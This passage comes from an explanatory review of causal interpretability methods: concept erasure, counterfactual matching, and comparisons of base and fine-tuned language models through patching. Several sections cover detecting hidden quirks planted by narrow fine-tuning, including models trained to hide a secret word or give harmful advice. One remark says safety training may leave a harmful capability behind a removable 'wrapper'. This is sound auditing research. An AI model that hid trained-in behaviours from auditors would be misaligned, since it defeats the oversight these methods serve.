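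CausaLM's control concept is meant to prevent this, and Feder and colleagues blame the lack of one for INLP's large overestimates in the table above. They also used INLP's default classifier on the edited embeddings, which may explain some of the gap. But a control concept cannot solve the problem completely. If the embedding still shows who is a nurse, anyone can guess gender with 90% accuracy. The more closely two concepts are correlated, the harder it is to remove one and keep the other. The gender experiments did not test this, because Feder and colleagues built the sentences without additional confounders.

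### Matching and rewriting texts

Matching estimates a concept's effect without editing embeddings. Suppose a review praises the service, and a researcher wants to know how the prediction would change if it complained about the service instead. The researcher finds another review that complains about the service but has the same labels for food, ambiance and noise, and uses the difference between the two predictions as the estimate. Abraham and colleagues included matching as a simple baseline, and it beat almost every other method, including CausaLM. INLP tied with it on one measure, which is based only on the direction of the effect.

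The comparison somewhat favored the matching method, which used predicted labels for every aspect of the review and took as input the change whose effect it had to estimate. CausaLM and INLP had neither advantage. They estimate the effect of a review no longer mentioning the service, so their estimate is the same whether the actual edit deleted praise for the service or turned it into a complaint. For an auditor who wants to know the effect of a particular change, this is a weakness in the methods themselves.

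By 2023, language models could write the counterfactuals. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked one to change a concept in a review while keeping the confounding concepts fixed. These rewrites gave excellent estimates on CEBaB. Matching was up to 1,000 times faster than generating rewrites, and averaging over several matches improved its estimates. Gat and colleagues also proved that approximate counterfactuals rank the effects of two changes correctly if the average prediction for them equals the average for true counterfactuals. A language model's rewrites may not meet that condition.

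### Scoring the methods against known effects

Toker and colleagues tested this with texts whose causes they had specified themselves. Their benchmark, LIBERTy, covers interviews with nurses, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. For each text, a program draws the concepts from a set of equations in which, for example, a nurse's gender influences her department. GPT-4o then writes the text at temperature zero from those concepts, a template and some details about the person. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, keeps the random numbers the same, recalculates whatever depends on that concept, and has GPT-4o write the text again. In one example, changing a nurse from male to female also moved the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care.

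They scored each method in two ways. The first is how far its estimates are from the known effects, where 0 is perfect. The second is how often it correctly identifies which of two changes raises a class's probability more, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. These are the results for the posts about symptoms, the only dataset on which they ran LEACE.

| Method | Distance from true effect | Correct order |
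|---|---|---|
| Matching by embeddings from a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |

LEACE's scores average over three explained models and the other methods' scores over five, so small differences between them mean little. But LEACE scored far below matching and was no better than chance at getting the order right. Toker and colleagues did not test CausaLM.

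The language model's rewrites also did worse than matching on the other two datasets. Toker and colleagues argue that the rewrites had done so well on CEBaB because they resembled human edits. The two benchmarks also measure different effects. CEBaB's editors held everything else constant, whereas in LIBERTy a change of gender can also change the department, and a language model that has not been given the equations is unlikely to guess that. A prompt telling it which concepts might change did not help. In Toker and colleagues' comparison on the job applications, that prompt had an average error of 0.57, against 0.54 for one that kept every other concept fixed, though they describe the first as the best of the four they tested.

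The winning method may have done well partly because of which models were tested. It uses a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to find matches, and its average error was 0.16 when the model to be explained was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. For GPT-4o the error was 0.48, only slightly better than the 0.52 for matching by predicted concepts. Estimates for a commercial chat model are therefore likely to be much less accurate than the method's overall average error of 0.34 suggests.

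Toker and colleagues also used the counterfactuals to measure how strongly GPT-4o responds to demographic concepts. In the job applications, changing an applicant's gender shifted the model's probabilities by a total of 0.208, compared with a true effect of 0.369 in the equations. For age, the figures were 0.355 and 0.913. They suspect that post-training made the model less sensitive to such concepts, but they did not test this by comparing GPT-4o with its base model. In the interviews with nurses, however, GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any of the other four models, at 0.724 against a true effect of 0.484.

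## Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version

Testing Toker and colleagues' suspicion about GPT-4o's post-training would require access to its base model. With both versions of a model, researchers can define fine-tuning as the treatment and use the base model as the untreated case. Fine-tuning leaves the original weights intact, so researchers can run both models on the same prompt and observe the outcomes with and without fine-tuning.

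Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version shows how one training run changed one model, but not which part of the training caused the change or whether another run of the same kind would have the same effect.

### What the treatment includes

A developer who fine-tunes a model chooses the data, the objective (what the training rewards), the number of training steps and a random seed, which sets the order of the examples, among other things. The difference between the base and tuned models is the combined effect of these choices. To separate their effects, the developer needs control runs that start from the same base model and change one choice at a time.

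Suppose a company trains a model on pairs of answers to harmful requests, rewarding it for preferring the refusal.

| Training run | Share of harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.20 |
| Full run | 0.80 |
| Other data: pairs of answers about cooking and travel | 0.35 |
| Other objective: imitating the preferred answers | 0.65 |
| Half the steps | 0.77 |
| Two other seeds | 0.76 and 0.83 |

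Fine-tuning raised refusals by 0.60, but fine-tuning on cooking and travel data raised them by 0.15, so 0.45 of the increase depends on the data being about harmful requests. Training on comparisons between answers, rather than on answers to imitate, added 0.15. Halving the number of training steps gave a result within the range of the three full runs, so the extra steps may have made no difference. These contributions need not add up to 0.60, because the effect of one choice can depend on the others.

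Testing the two models on more prompts would not replace control runs. The pairs that companies release, such as Meta's Llama 3.2 and its Instruct version, usually come without control runs, so a difference between them is the combined effect of everything done in fine-tuning.

### Leaderboards and the shared base model

Training many models is expensive, so some researchers study models that others have already fine-tuned. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table with the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks. It identifies the base model for 3,360 of these models.

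The base model is a confounder in such data. It affects the scores directly, and it can also affect the choice of fine-tuning data, since developers may fine-tune different base models differently. On the benchmark's hardest maths problems, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.29 with no instruction tuning, while instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B averaged 0.11. If most people who used a certain dataset started from Qwen, the dataset would appear to improve maths scores even if it had no effect. A strong base model also tends to raise several scores at once, so two abilities can be correlated across the leaderboard even if neither affects the other.

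Jin and colleagues therefore analysed the models separately for each base model. They assumed that three hidden capabilities, z, determine the six scores, x, through the same linear map for every base model:

x = Gz

Within each base model, each capability depends on the ones before it in some order and on an independent source of variation. The strength of these links can differ between base models. Hierarchical Component Analysis first finds the independent sources for each base model, then searches for one order and one map from scores to capabilities that fit all the base models.

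The best fit used Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Its "inexactness" was 0.04, which means that on average at most 4% of the variation in each supposedly independent source came from the other sources. The capabilities were ordered from general ability to instruction following to mathematics. The fit is a little less impressive because the team left out a fifth base model, Qwen2-7B, which fitted worse. With six base models, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following.

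The link from instruction following to mathematics remained after that check, but part of it comes from how the two capabilities are calculated. The "instruction following" capability is a weighted mixture of scores, with a weight of 0.93 on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, and 0.77 on the maths benchmark. The "mathematics" capability is almost exactly the maths score, so the two would be correlated even if following instructions had no effect on mathematical ability.

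An experiment gives better evidence. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on about 500 examples of IFEval's own instruction data.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Maths before | Maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

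Maths performance improved in the two Qwen models but not in Llama or Gemma. Jin and colleagues count this as support for the link, which they had found to be stronger in Qwen than in Llama. But the gains are small, and a control run that fine-tuned the models on 500 unrelated examples would show how much of the improvement could come from any fine-tuning.

The table also shows why they advise researchers to estimate a CATE for each base model. Across the four base models, the same treatment raised the IFEval score by 0.17 to 0.47, and the average of 0.30 describes none of them well. But adjusting for the base model doesn't remove every confounder. A team with better data may also train for longer, and the leaderboard doesn't record training time.

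### Patching between two models

Researchers can find where in the network a difference arises by patching activations from one model into the other while both process the same prompt. Ordinary activation patching instead uses one model and two prompts. The models need the same architecture and must receive exactly the same tokens. If only the assistant gets chat formatting, the comparison mixes the effect of the formatting with the effect of fine-tuning.

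In the earlier example of the company's model, the outcome is the average probability of refusing a harmful request, which is 0.20 for the base model and 0.80 for the fine-tuned one.

1. Run both models on each request and save the activations at layer 10.
2. To insert the change, run the base model again with the tuned model's layer-10 activations, and let the base model's later layers finish the computation. The outcome is 0.50.
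3. To remove the change, run the tuned model with the base model's layer-10 activations. The outcome is 0.70.

Inserting the tuned activations produces 0.30 of the 0.60 gain, or half of it. Removing them loses only 0.10, or a sixth.

If the patch replaces layer 10's entire output at every token, the later layers use nothing that the receiving model computed in its first ten layers. Each patched run is then in effect a new model made from the early layers of one model and the late layers of the other, which helps explain the gap.

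| | Base model's later layers | Tuned model's later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's layers 1–10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Tuned model's layers 1–10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The changes to the early layers add 0.30 alone, and the changes to the later layers add 0.50 alone. Together they add only 0.60, so their effects partly overlap. For example, fine-tuning may have made the early layers better at marking requests as harmful and also made the later layers trigger refusal on weaker evidence. A researcher who only inserted activations would conclude that half of the effect arises by layer 10, while one who only removed them would conclude that a sixth does.

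Other explanations are possible. Because probabilities can't exceed 1, a change near the top of the scale can look small. That explains little of the gap here, since the shares are still 50% and 19% in log-odds. The base model's later layers weren't trained on the tuned model's activations, so some of the rise to 0.50 could come from the unfamiliar input. When researchers patch only one attention head, other heads in the same layers may compensate.

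The opposite result, where inserting the early changes has little effect but removing them has a large one, would suggest that they are needed but work only with the later changes.

### Is preference tuning confined to one layer?

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used this method on Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version. The data were 80 prompts from an Anthropic dataset, each with one answer that human annotators had chosen and one they had rejected. The outcome was the model's preference for the chosen answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻:

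Y = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)

Patching the tuned model's activations into the base model, one layer at a time, raised Y most in the middle layers. Chaudhury used LASSO, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero, to predict the patching effect from the distance between the two models' activations. Of the 16 layers, only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient. At layer 9, patching in a version of the tuned activations that kept only four directions had an effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. The paper concludes that this kind of tuning acts through a few directions in the middle of the network.

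The evidence that layer 8 is responsible for the improvement is weak. Its coefficient is negative (−0.18), so a larger difference between the models at that layer predicted a smaller gain in Y, which is odd if the layer is responsible for that gain. LASSO also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest, and neighbouring layers usually have similar activations, so a single non-zero coefficient doesn't show that only one layer matters.

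A peak in the middle layers is also hard to explain if the patch replaces a layer's whole output. Replacing the last layer's output should reproduce almost all of the tuned model's behaviour. If patching a middle layer has a much larger effect than patching the last, the patched model must prefer the chosen answers more strongly than the tuned model does.

The size of the effect suggests a possible reason. A rise of 160 in Y multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by e¹⁶⁰. An answer's log-probability is a sum over all its words, so a patch that makes the model worse at predicting text in general will raise Y whenever the rejected answer is longer. Such damage, if it accounts for much of the effect, could also explain why four directions, which can hold very little of what a text says, had the same effect as the full activations. Dividing each log-probability by the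 answer's length would be a simple check. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the tuned model had supervised or preference training. Chaudhury acknowledges that using one pair of models and a small dataset limits the conclusions.

### Moving weights instead of activations

An activation can differ between the base and fine-tuned models even where fine-tuning left the nearby weights unchanged. For example, a head in layer 15 may behave differently only because it receives different information from layer 3. Patching the head's activation would have a large effect, even though fine-tuning made the important change in an earlier layer.

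*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by copying a single component's weights from the tuned model into the base model. The prompt stays the same, and the copied component receives its input from the base model's earlier layers.

They applied this to instruction following. Since a free-form answer has no single word to score, they measured an internal state instead. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction, and averaged the differences between its activations at one position to get a direction v. The outcome F is how similar a model's activation at that position is to v. For a component c, the weight-patching score is

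E(c) = mean of [F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

with the mean taken over prompts. Sun and colleagues compute a second score in the same way, but replace the component's activation instead of its weights. Suppose F is 0.10 in the base model and 0.50 in the tuned one (invented figures).

| Component | F with tuned activation | Score | F with tuned weights | Score |
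|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head in layer 3 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Head in layer 15 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Putting the layer 15 head's fine-tuned weights into the base model has almost no effect, even though the head looks more important when judged by activations. This suggests that the head mostly passes on changes made earlier, perhaps by the head in layer 3.

Sun and colleagues report that components in shallow layers appeared to be the source of the instruction-following state, attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed it, and later components turned it into a response. Using the scores to guide the merging of several specialised models into one also gave the best average performance over the combinations tested.

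A language model has too many neurons to patch one by one, so their effects are estimated by multiplying each weight's change by the gradient of F with respect to that weight. Like attribution patching, this method has the weakness of treating the network as linear.

A low weight score also doesn't prove that a component's new weights are unimportant. Fine-tuning changes all the weights together, so the new weights in layer 15, for example, may work only with those in layer 3. Copying both at once would test this. Even when F is high, meaning the base model's internal state is like the tuned model's, the base model may fail to follow the instruction.

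### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers often fine-tune a model on one narrow topic to give it a known quirk, then test whether their methods can find the quirk. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that this test may be too easy. The study covered 33 such models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, for example about baking cakes, six on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine, and six to play a game in which they hide a secret word. The remaining model had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

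For each model, they ran the base and tuned versions on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_tuned − h_base)

The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but δ still revealed the fine-tuning's topic. At the best position, 20–80% of the top words decoded from δ were relevant to that topic. Adding a multiple of δ to the tuned model's activations made the model write text like its fine-tuning data.

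They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. With δ and five questions to each model, the agent identified the broad objective in 91% of cases. The best agent without δ did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. Another language model graded the answers, but changing the grader made little difference.

To find out what the shift does, Minder and colleagues removed it from the tuned model. They replaced the tuned activation's component along δ with the base model's and left everything else as it was:

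h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned

where P projects a vector onto the direction of δ. If δ points along the first axis, the tuned activation is (3, 4) and the base activation is (1, 2), then the patched activation is (1, 4). The causal effect is the change in the tuned model's prediction error, or loss, on a set of texts D:

Effect(D) = Loss(tuned, patched; D) − Loss(tuned; D)

A positive effect means that the shift helped the model predict those texts. On the fine-tuning data, the effect was clearly positive in all three models tested, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. On ordinary web text, it was negative for Qwen and Llama, so removing the shift improved their predictions. Minder and colleagues take this as evidence of overfitting. Every training example is about the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by always making that subject more likely, whatever the prompt.

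When Gemma 3 processed web text, removing the shift made its predictions slightly worse, but replacing other directions with the base model's values did about the same damage. The researchers attribute this to Gemma's activations having moved so far during fine-tuning that copying back almost any part of the base model's activations disrupts the model. The web-text result is therefore not evidence about this particular shift in Gemma. The result on the fine-tuning data still holds, because there δ had a much larger effect than the other directions did.

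Mixing ordinary web text into the training data substantially reduced the traces, even at one text for every ten fine-tuning examples. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade was no higher than the grade for identifying the broad topic. The mixing also made Llama learn the intended false facts less well. Fine-tuning a model to chat, which uses much more varied data, left little or no trace. A method that works well on narrowly tuned models may therefore do much worse on an ordinary assistant.

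### Probes and SAEs on a changed model

Researchers may also want to train a probe or sparse autoencoder on the base model and apply it to the fine-tuned one. The tool can fail on the fine-tuned model even when the mechanism is the same, so failure alone doesn't show that the mechanism has changed.

Suppose a probe computes w·h + b from an activation h and labels a film review positive if the result is above zero. Fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation, with w·δ = −2, and changes the next layer to cancel the shift, so the model's answers stay the same. A positive review that used to score 1.5 now scores −0.5, so the probe labels it negative. Every score has dropped by 2, so moving the threshold from 0 to −2 would restore the original labels.

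A rotation degrades the old probe more. If the tuned model stores sentiment along a direction at 60° to the base model's direction, and later layers read it from there, the old probe picks up only half of the signal, since cos 60° = 0.5. Changing the threshold won't fix this, but training a new probe on the tuned model's activations will. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so it is unlikely to rotate all directions by a large angle. According to earlier work that Minder and colleagues cite, some behavioural directions stay the same after instruction tuning.

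A sparse autoencoder that learned its directions from the base model's activations may also fail to represent δ, which raises its reconstruction error. Or it may represent δ with existing features that happen to point the same way, and those features will then appear active in every text. A researcher could easily mistake this for a concept that fine-tuning had strengthened.

Training a second autoencoder on the tuned model doesn't solve this, because its features could differ from the first one's just because of a different random seed, as Paulo and Belrose found. Minder and colleagues mention two alternatives. Researchers can train a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for both models, or they can continue training the base model's autoencoder on the tuned model and track which features change.

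A probe that still works after fine-tuning shows that the information is still there, but the tuned model may have stopped using it. To compare mechanisms, researchers should find the direction that encodes the information separately in each model, change it by a comparable amount, and compare the effects on the output.

### How much difference to expect by chance

A measured difference between the two models is hard to interpret until researchers know how large it would be if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Suppose they find a circuit of 20 edges in each model, and the two circuits share 15 edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.60. They then search the base model twice with resampled prompts and get two 20-edge circuits with an index of 0.65, or about 16 shared edges. Resampling the prompts changes the circuit almost as much, so the index of 0.60 is little evidence that fine-tuning replaced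 a good part of it.

This is a realistic worry, because circuits were unstable under resampling in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. A fair comparison would resample the prompts many times and search both models for circuits each time. Researchers can then compare the overlap between the two models' circuits with the overlap within each model, which may differ because circuits may be less stable in one model than in the other. If circuits overlap at least as much between the models as within them, the experiment provides no evidence of a change, though it may have been too noisy to detect one.

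Resampling prompts accounts only for noise in the search. To claim that the content of the fine-tuning data changed the circuit, researchers also need the control runs described earlier. If a model fine-tuned on cooking and travel differs from the base model as much as the model fine-tuned on harmful requests does, the change can't be attributed to the harmful requests.

Patching between models needs its own null comparison. Minder and colleagues used differences between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat data. The model produces such differences itself, so its later layers probably respond to them. They chose these differences over random vectors because most random directions may have little effect on later layers, which would make almost any real direction look important. They averaged the effects of 64 of these differences, and this baseline revealed the problem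 with Gemma. Chaudhury used two other controls, patching in randomised activations and patching a model's own activations back into itself, which should change nothing.

### Using the base model during fine-tuning

Some researchers use the base and fine-tuned models together to improve fine-tuning. In *Preserving Commonsense Knowledge from Pre-trained Language Models via Causal Inference*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop models from forgetting what they learned in pretraining. In their causal graph, the pretraining data affect only the base model's representation of a text, while the fine-tuned model's answer depends on the text and its own new representation. The pretraining data therefore have no effect on the answer in this graph, so fine-tuning appears to erase everything the model learned in pretraining.

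That conclusion depends on leaving an arrow out of the causal graph. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, which is the main way pretraining influences the fine-tuned model. Zheng and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore this influence because it fades during training, but they also accept that it doesn't fade completely in real models.

Their remedy trains the model to give the right answer to a question even when it is given a related question with the same answer. On QASC, a science question set, accuracy rose from 54.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 57.6%. Using random questions instead of related ones gave 55.8%, so about half of the gain did not depend on choosing related questions. The method may be useful, but its success is only weak evidence for the graph.

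In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep a frozen copy of the base model during training to help the tuned model avoid misleading cues. They trained BERT to classify reviews as positive or negative, and inserted a source name, Amazon or Yelp, that matched the label 90% of the time. They look for features on which the frozen and tuned versions agree, since the frozen copy never learned the false link between source and label. They then average the model's predictions over low-level features taken from other reviews, so that a name like "Amazon" has less influence.

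When the source name matched the label only 10% of the time in the test data, the method scored 49.2 on F1 (a measure of accuracy out of 100), and ordinary fine-tuning scored 37.8. When Yu and colleagues replaced the frozen copy's representation with a second copy of the tuned one, the score fell to 37.2, so the gain depended on the base model. But 49.2 is about what guessing would score with two equally common labels. Averaging the weights from several points in training, which needs no causal model, scored 47.4. In another experiment, where common words such as "the" were the misleading cue, weight averaging did better than the causal method unless the researchers made the cue several times stronger.

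## What fine-tuning has been found to change inside models

Researchers comparing base and fine-tuned models have proposed three accounts of what fine-tuning does. It may strengthen a mechanism the base model already had, add a small change on top of old capabilities that remain, or alter how components are connected.

### A stronger version of the same mechanism

Entity tracking means following what a text says about each thing in it. A typical test prompt describes seven objects in seven boxes, with phrases such as "the key is in Box B", and ends with "Box B contains the". Choosing one of the objects at random would be correct 14% of the time.

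Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave this test to Meta's base model LLaMA-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was trained on user-shared conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic. Goat's developers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, while FLoat's training changed all the weights.

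Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model. They then tested those heads in all four models by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average and leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
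| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 |

In Goat, the base model's circuit alone reaches an accuracy of 0.73, or 89% of the full model's 0.82. Random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 0.01. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72.

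The researchers also worked out what the heads do. Some find the position of the right object in the list, others pass that position on to the last token, and a final group fetches the object at that position. In one experiment, they took the position heads' outputs from a prompt whose answer was the third object and put them into a prompt whose answer was the first object. The model then tended to name the third object in the second prompt's list. The heads had the same functions in all four models.

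Finally, they patched heads between models. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into LLaMA raised its accuracy to the tuned models' level, and copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position gave a smaller but substantial gain. This supports a shared mechanism, since LLaMA's later layers could use the tuned models' activations. It doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the fetching heads, since those heads come last in the circuit and their outputs may only reflect improvements in earlier parts of it.

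Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism, but they cautioned that they had studied only one task and three tuned models. The word "existing" is also open to doubt, because more than half of the heads in each tuned circuit were not in the base model's circuit.

### A thin layer over capabilities that remain

At about the same time, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small models and artificial tasks to test whether fine-tuning removes old capabilities (*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*). In the main experiment, they pretrained a model to count particular letters in a string. In one version, the model had to count a's in 99.9% of the counting examples and b's in the other 0.1%. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's.

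Each string in the fine-tuning data had exactly one more b than a, so a model that could already count a's could get the number of b's by adding one. This shortcut gives the right answer, 5, for a string with four a's and five b's, but it gives 3 for a string with two a's and seven b's. The fine-tuned models did well only on strings that fitted the pattern, so they had learned the shortcut.

These models also stopped giving the right answer when asked to count a's. But when Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, chosen to restore the old task, the models could count a's again and got worse at the new task. The researchers call the removed part a "wrapper", a small addition that changes what the model does with a capability it still has. A probe could still read the number of a's from the activations.

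A further test of this was to fine-tune the models back towards the old task. Models that had learned the shortcut counted a's perfectly again after about 3,000 training steps. A comparison model pretrained to count b's instead of a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (the size of each change to the weights). If counting b's had been common in pretraining, the ability to count a's came back in 100 to 1,000 steps.

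Jain and colleagues repeated the test on language models that wrote simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. At the start of this retraining, one fine-tuned model and a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining both wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56% and the control in 31%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each rests on only 16 stories. The training loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

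The wrapper was clearest when the learning rate was small and the data contained a shortcut. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut, fine-tuning also changed the model's attention patterns. Jain and colleagues define a capability as something a linear probe can read from some layer, so by this definition a capability can remain even if the model has stopped using it. Pruning and retraining provide stronger evidence because they restored the behaviour.

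If safety training only leaves a harmful capability intact behind a wrapper, a developer could accidentally remove the wrapper while fine-tuning the model for something else.

### Rewired connections

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier studies had mostly chosen tasks the base model could already do, and instead used arithmetic tasks that it did badly.

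| Task | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting numbers up to 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% |
| Adding and subtracting numbers up to 500 | 9.9% | 63.6% |
| Multiplying and dividing | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Continuing number sequences | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Finding the least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% |

They fine-tuned three open models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters, mostly using LoRA, and searched for a circuit at each of several points in training. Their method was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, and they kept the top 5% of edges. To measure change, they counted the nodes (components) or edges that joined or left the circuit between one point and the next, divided by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged the result:

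Δ = (1/n) Σₜ (number that changed from t to t + 1) / (number in the initial circuit)

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and both rates fell as accuracy levelled off. Wang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly reorganises the connections between components to form a new circuit.

For example, suppose the initial circuit has two edges, A→C and B→D, and the final one has A→D and B→C. All four nodes remain, so the node change is 0. The circuit has lost two edges and gained two, so the edge change is 4/2, or 200%.

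By the same arithmetic, noise will also affect edges more than nodes. If many edges have scores close to the 5% threshold, small errors can move them in and out of the circuit while the nodes they connect stay in it. Wang and colleagues showed that their circuits were more stable under changes to the data than circuits from a network with random weights, but they didn't subtract the instability caused by changing the data from the changes they measured during training. Some of the apparent rewiring could therefore be noise, as in the resampling experiments described earlier.

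One experiment provides evidence that the edge changes are meaningful. Adding trainable parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most gave accuracy 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points higher, across five tasks, than adding the same number to five random layers. However, a developer would have to fine-tune the model once to find those layers before fine-tuning it again.

### Does the choice of task explain the disagreement?

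Wang and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A model that is right 10% of the time may have no good mechanism to strengthen. A circuit found in such a model captures the mechanism behind its mostly wrong answers, so it is not surprising that training replaces that circuit.

The two earlier studies fit the explanation less well, because they don't divide cleanly into tasks the base model could do and tasks it couldn't. LLaMA-7B scored 66% on entity tracking, and arithmetic training raised that by 16 points. Wang and colleagues' base model already scored 47% on the easiest addition task, far above what it would have scored by guessing numbers at random.

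Jain and colleagues' counting experiment is a harder case for the explanation. Only 0.1% of the pretraining examples involved counting b's, so the model had little practice at the new task. Fine-tuning still produced a wrapper, because the model's existing ability to count a's could give the right answers after a small adjustment. A base model's accuracy on a task may be a poor guide to whether it has a capability that fine-tuning can reuse.

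Much of the disagreement may also come from what the researchers counted. Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads and their functions, and found both largely preserved. Wang and colleagues also found that the components in their circuits stayed similar, but that the edges between them changed. Prakash and colleagues reported no comparable figure for edges, so both results could be true of the same model.

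The fine-tuning data also differed. Wang and colleagues trained on the task they tested, while Prakash and colleagues tested entity tracking in models trained on arithmetic or conversation. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to fine-tune one base model on tasks it does well and tasks it does badly, then measure heads and edges the same way for both. Wang and colleagues didn't include a task their base models already did well. They could have partly tested this by checking whether edges changed less for sums up to 100 than for sums up to 500, since the base model was much better at the smaller range. They plot the change rates for each range but don't relate them to starting accuracy.

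### Large changes in unimportant layers

All three accounts assume that a large change inside a model is a clue to why its behaviour changed. Li, Sen and colleagues tested this assumption in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (September 2026). They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for judging sentiment, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

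The study measured change by comparing each layer's attention patterns and activations before and after fine-tuning. It measured importance by scoring the fine-tuned model's edges with edge attribution patching and keeping the top 400. With only those edges active, the models kept at least 90% of their performance.

Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the amount of change is only weakly related to causal importance.

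They measured concentration with normalised entropy, which is 1 when a quantity is spread evenly over the layers and 0 when it is all in one layer:

H = −(Σ pₗ log₂ pₗ) / log₂ L

Here pₗ is layer l's share of the total and L is the number of layers. In a model with four layers, shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 give about 0.99, and shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 give 0.46. For the importance scores, H was between 0.40 and 0.74, consistently lower than for the changes in attention, so importance is more concentrated than change. Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the layers, so it can't show whether the same layers rank highest on both measures. To judge that, Li and colleagues compare the layer profiles, without a correlation coefficient.

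Another difficulty is that they measured each edge's importance for performing the task, not for the improvement from fine-tuning. An edge could matter just as much in the base model as in the tuned one and so contribute nothing to the gain. Patching components between the two models would show more directly where the gain comes from.

In a test with real patches, replacing the contributions of the 400 edges with corrupted ones lowered performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random edges. The gap supports the ranking, but the large drop for random edges suggests that the intervention also does a lot of general damage.

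Li and colleagues then asked whether tasks that share important edges help or harm each other. When the tasks were of the same kind, training on one usually helped with the other. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the two sentiment datasets shared about 40% of their top edges, and training on one improved performance on the other by 52%. When the tasks were of different kinds, training on one made the model worse at the other. Li and colleagues report that this loss tended to be larger when the tasks shared more edges, with a positive correlation in every model (0.5 for GPT-2 Small).

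The published figures for the 24 pairs of different tasks don't support this for every model. The correlation between overlap and loss is about 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.07 for GPT-2 Small and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, the pair with the most overlap (46.75%) had a loss of 2.2%, while the pair with the least (3.5%) had a loss of 87.8%. Unless the plots use other data, the reported pattern holds clearly only in the smallest Qwen model and may not hold in the largest model tested.

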